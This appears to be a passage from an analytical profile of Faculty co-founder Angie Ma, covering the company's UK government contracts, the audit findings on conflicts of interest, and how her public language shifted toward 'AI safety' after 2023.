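Ma's reported reason is commercial. The attention took up time and perhaps put off clients, and political work was presumably not worth the trouble. An ethical reason would be that such modelling is unfair to voters, or that a company advising the government should not also help one side win power. Ma may well have had ethical reservations too. A company that left political work because of the publicity could return once it faded, whereas one that left on principle would have to explain what was wrong with the work and which clients it would now refuse.

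### The government contracts

Faculty evidently used "political work" to mean work for parties and campaigns, because it kept working for government departments. Its contracts with them were worth about £3 million between early 2018 and July 2020, and critics pointed to how many people in government had ties to the company.

Cummings was by then the prime minister's chief adviser, and Ben Warner was also advising the government. The Week reported that a company owned by Cummings had paid Faculty almost £260,000 over two years, and that neither side would explain why. Lord Agnew, a Cabinet Office minister whose responsibilities included the Government Digital Service, owned £90,000 of shares in Faculty. The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption put his holding at 5 per cent of one class of the company's shares. A Faculty executive also sat on the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation,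 the government's advisory body on the responsible use of AI, when the centre hired Faculty.

The pandemic made these connections more sensitive because departments could award urgent contracts without competition. One £400,000 contract was for analysing social media posts, utility bills and credit ratings alongside government data. No other firm could bid for it, according to Privacy International's *Faculty wins £400,000 UK government contract to analyse social media data*.

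NHSX, then the health service's technology unit, gave Faculty a larger contract, worth £2.3 million, to help run a store of Covid-19 data. Digital Health's *Cabinet minister owned £90,000 shares in Faculty at time of NHSX contract* (2020) adds that an earlier NHSX contract originally let Faculty train its technology on NHS data and profit from it, as the news site openDemocracy had reported. Government lawyers said a later amendment had resolved the issue.

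Faculty replied that it followed best practice on conflicts of interest and the government's procurement procedures. It said its executive had taken no part in the ethics centre's decision. Agnew gave up control of his shares in August 2020 but remained entitled to the returns.

The National Audit Office, which checks public spending for Parliament, examined 20 contracts that it had chosen because they looked risky, including three of Faculty's. According to its report, *Government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic*, the departments had no record of considering conflicts of interest for two of the three. For the third, with NHSX, officials had considered conflicts of interest and found none, but had not recorded why they chose Faculty.

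The National Audit Office's *Investigation into government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) found that ministers with potential conflicts had properly declared their interests, and found "no evidence of their involvement in procurement decisions or contract management".

That finding counts strongly against the suspicion that Agnew steered work to a company he partly owned. It does not show that Faculty was the best choice. The auditors criticised the departments' records, not Faculty's conduct. They also found that the ministerial code explained how to handle a minister's interests within one department, but not when the minister had responsibilities across government, as Agnew did. He could follow the code while officials in other departments hired Faculty without knowing that a minister held shares in it.

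Ma does not appear to have discussed these contracts publicly. When she says that people must be able to trust AI, she is talking about how engineers design it and whether they understand its users. These complaints were about who chose the supplier, who owned it and who wrote down the reasons for the choice, so a better-designed model would not have settled any of them.

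## How Ma's public wording changed after 2023

Between 2017 and 2019, profiles of Ma emphasised business value, finished projects and training. From January 2024, "human-first", "human-led" and "safe" appear repeatedly in her interviews and in descriptions of her work. By then ChatGPT had made AI a common boardroom topic and the British government had hosted an international summit on AI safety, so she may have picked up language that was becoming common. But she says she had known people concerned with AI safety since about 2007.

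### Business value, 2017 to 2019

The business site Startups.co.uk profiled Ma in *Inspiring women*, which it linked to its 2017 start-up ranking, where her company came 39th. The profile credits her and her team with "disruptive AI", more than 150 projects, clients such as easyJet and the BBC, and Sherlock ML, a platform for data scientists, but it does not mention risk.

In October 2018 the technology publisher O'Reilly described Ma, in a profile for one of its conferences, as passionate about uses of machine learning that "generate business value". Its conference profile of her a year later kept the phrase and added that she advised senior leaders on skills.

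Her courses at these conferences had the same practical purpose. She taught one in San Jose on 5 and 6 March 2018 with Maria Diaz, and another on 14 and 15 October 2019 with Richard Sargeant and Joshua Muncke. Both were billed as showing managers what "is (and isn't) possible" with the technology, which anticipates her later warnings about hype. O'Reilly had already changed its label for the subject by 2019, advertising the San Jose course as an introduction to "data science and machine learning" and the later one as an introduction to "AI and machine learning".

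Old profiles are less reliable evidence than they look, because people edit and reuse them. The page for the March 2018 course calls her company Faculty, a name it adopted only in 2019, and credits it with more than 300 projects. The page for October 2018 gives 120, so somebody must have updated the March page later. Around 2024, Alejandro Cremades published his interview with her beside an outdated biography, which gave the 2017 figure of 150 projects and presented Sherlock ML as the company's product.

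An undated profile on The Org, a site that publishes company organisation charts, helps to fill the gap before 2024. It probably dates from the early 2020s, because it lists Ma as chief people officer, and she was still chief operating officer in October 2019. It also says Faculty's fellowship had just over 250 graduates, whereas she told Cremades there were more than 500. The profile covers the fellowship, her projects and her training of executives, including at Ashridge Business School, but again does not mention safety.

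### Human-first AI, 2024 and 2025

The earliest known use of "human-first" in connection with Ma is in the headline of UKTN's 5 January 2024 interview with her. By 8 March she was using the term herself, in an interview with TNW. TNW's description of Faculty's mission puts "human-led" in quotation marks, but the word "safe" in the same sentence is the interviewer's.

Ma told Cremades around this time that she wanted to help organisations benefit from AI "whilst mitigating the risks because there are risks associated with it". She did not say which risks. The remark came at the end of a long answer that was mainly about return on investment.

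Her wording was firmer in March 2025, when she told Entrepreneur UK that AI would do a great deal for public services and the workforce, but that its use must always be "safe, connected and human-first". In 2024 she had presented risk as something to manage while pursuing the benefits, whereas here she made safety a condition of using AI at all. Half a sentence is limited evidence of a change, however. She had just called AI one of the few tools that could keep Britain competitive, and she did not explain what would make a use unsafe or who should stop it.

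Her speaker profile for London Tech Week, an annual technology conference, contains the strongest safety language, calling Faculty a world leader in "AI safety". The profile is undated but almost certainly from 2025. London Tech Week's *AI As Co-Founder* (2025) lists Ma on a panel on 10 June that year, while its *2026 Speakers* (2026), as of late May, does not include her in the alphabetical list or among the headline speakers. The profile's writer evidently did not choose the safety wording to suit the panel, which the organisers advertised as being about how AI could "supercharge growth".

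The older way of describing her remained in use. The Independent introduced its undated video of her by saying that Faculty helps businesses "make better decisions with data", and did not mention safety.

### What changed in government

The UK hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It focused mainly on frontier AI, particularly the danger that very capable models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, or could escape human control. During the summit the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, launched the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests such models. In February 2025 a new government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

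These events gave "AI safety" official backing and created paid work for companies that could test models. Faculty was well placed to get this work. *The Guardian* reported in January 2025 that the company had worked closely with the government on AI safety. Tech.eu also lists OpenAI and Anthropic among Faculty's customers for such work.

Ma's phrases fit this new agenda only loosely. The Bletchley Park summit was about what the most powerful models might do, whereas she was talking about how an ordinary organisation should use AI. Her hospital example involves a model that predicts a date, which was not the kind of model that caused concern at the summit. If she took the word "safe" from the summit, she used it for a mostly different subject.

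### Her contact with AI safety before Faculty

Ma told Cremades that a year into her doctorate she joined a community that was looking at AI, "particularly" AI safety, and realised she was studying the wrong subject. She said this was 16 or 17 years earlier, which would be about 2007. She told Entrepreneur UK that DeepMind's founders had introduced her to AI during the same period. DeepMind was founded in 2010, so she met them before the company existed.

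This account is plausible, but Ma gave it from memory in 2024 and 2025, when an early interest in safety had become an advantage for someone in her business. The two interviews do not corroborate each other, because she is the source of both. She also says more about her excitement than about any worry. She recalls that the technology "blew me away", and says she left academia because she wanted more impact and quicker results. It was Entrepreneur UK's writer who described her as a student "with an interest in AI safety".

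Asked what advice she would give her younger self, Ma told Cremades that people's understanding of the world is full of biases, and that a founder needs a "less wrong" model of it. LessWrong is the name of an online forum, founded in 2009, where people discuss biases in reasoning and where much early debate about AI safety took place. She may have picked up the phrase there, but it is also ordinary English, and a physicist could easily arrive at it alone.

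The company's early investors provide better evidence. Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype, invested in the company in 2016 as part of a £1.5 million round. He was already a prominent funder of AI safety work and had co-founded a research centre at Cambridge on risks to humanity's survival. Ma told Cremades that the early investors were people the company respected, with a "very well-aligned vision".

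Tallinn's investment shows that the founders had a link to the AI safety world years before the summit, but it is weaker evidence of what Ma thought. She did not name him in that answer or explain which vision they shared, and an investor worried about AI may back a company for several reasons, including profit. Startups.co.uk attributed the investors' interest to the company's technology and educational services.

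### Feige's talk in 2019

Faculty was using the phrase "AI safety" before 2023. In October 2019, the month of Ma's last known conference course, her colleague Ilya Feige gave a talk on fairness, explainability and robustness. In the talk's description, Feige called these "AI safety concerns" that were "already relevant for ML models in use today", and offered to demonstrate the "AI safety tools" that Faculty had built.

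With the word "already", Feige was applying the term "AI safety" to the faults of current software, while people who worried about AI safety at the time were often thinking of much more capable systems that did not yet exist. In his robustness work, for example, he studied how uncertain a model was about its predictions and whether slightly altered data would make them wrong. He also argued that explaining a model helps people find its failures, earns public trust, and makes good regulation easier to write.

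These were Feige's arguments, and nothing shows that Ma helped to write them, but as one of the company's leaders she very probably knew about the work. The talk shows that Faculty was working on safety before the government took it up. It does not explain why the term appeared so much later in descriptions of Ma.

### Belief, audience or sales

Judging by her interviews, Ma probably did not change her mind. She presents her interest in AI safety as older than the company and has not described a later change of belief. Nor does she name dangers she had previously overlooked or change her advice, for example by telling clients to avoid certain uses. She could still have become more worried after ChatGPT without telling an interviewer.

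A change of audience would explain much of the change in Ma's wording. If so, the wording should also differ between audiences at the same date, as it did in October 2019. Feige was addressing data scientists and engineers, who have to find and fix a model's faults, and he spoke of AI safety. Ma was teaching managers, who wanted to know what the technology could do for them, and her profile promised business value. By 2024 she was talking to journalists, whose readers had spent a year hearing about the dangers of AI.

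The surviving sources also differ in kind, since nearly everything from 2017 to 2019 is a short biography or a course description, while most of the later material comes from interviews. Interviewers can ask about risk, whereas conference biographies are written to attract attendees, so some of the apparent change in Ma may only reflect which sources have survived.

O'Reilly's October 2019 profile of Ma and London Tech Week's 2025 profile are both short biographies for technology conferences with many business people in the audience. The earlier one uses the phrase "business value" and the later one "AI safety", so audience and format alone don't explain the change in wording.

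The remaining explanation is commercial demand. If it is right, the new words should appear once customers want them, the company and its staff should use the same ones, and they should fade if demand does. The evidence fits the first two predictions well. The change came as governments and AI developers began paying for safety work, and Ma shares her key phrases with Faculty's advertising. When Accenture announced in January 2026 that it would buy the company, it promised clients "safe and secure AI solutions", while Marc Warner said that Faculty's vision "has always been" one of safe AI. Warner's remark shows that the language was part of the company's public identity by then, though it is not evidence of Ma's view.

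The third prediction is harder to test because demand has not clearly fallen. The government dropped "safety" from the institute's name in February 2025, but Ma still used "safe" in Entrepreneur UK in March, and her London Tech Week profile still included "AI safety" in June. So she was not simply copying the government's vocabulary. But Faculty's private customers still wanted safe systems, so she had little commercial reason to stop using the word.

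Ma's wording most likely changed because clients began to ask about safety, and her shift from addressing managers to addressing journalists probably added to the effect. She may have cared about safety since 2007 but kept quiet about it while clients were interested only in returns. The public record could also look the same if she had cared little about it. Early sales presentations, or an interview from before 2020 in which someone asked her about the dangers of AI, would help show which is true.

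### Frontier AI risk

Ma has no known public statement on whether people could lose control of advanced AI, how governments should regulate it, or whether developers should pause its development. She also has none on AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. Her known remarks from 2025 do not address these subjects, and there is no known interview with her from 2026.

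Ma came closest to addressing agents at the June 2025 panel, which the organisers introduced by describing AI as "stepping up as a co-founder". No record of what she said on stage is available. Her definition of human-first AI also leaves her view of agents unclear. She gave it when discussing a tool that advises hospital staff, and she has not said how many decisions an agent could make between human checks and still count as supporting people rather than replacing them.

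Ma's silence could reflect deep concern about frontier AI, little concern, or never having been asked. The views of people around her are not a reliable guide to her own. Tallinn signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but taking his money did not commit Ma to his opinions. Faculty's testing of frontier models shows that the company thinks they need checking, or at least that developers will pay for it.
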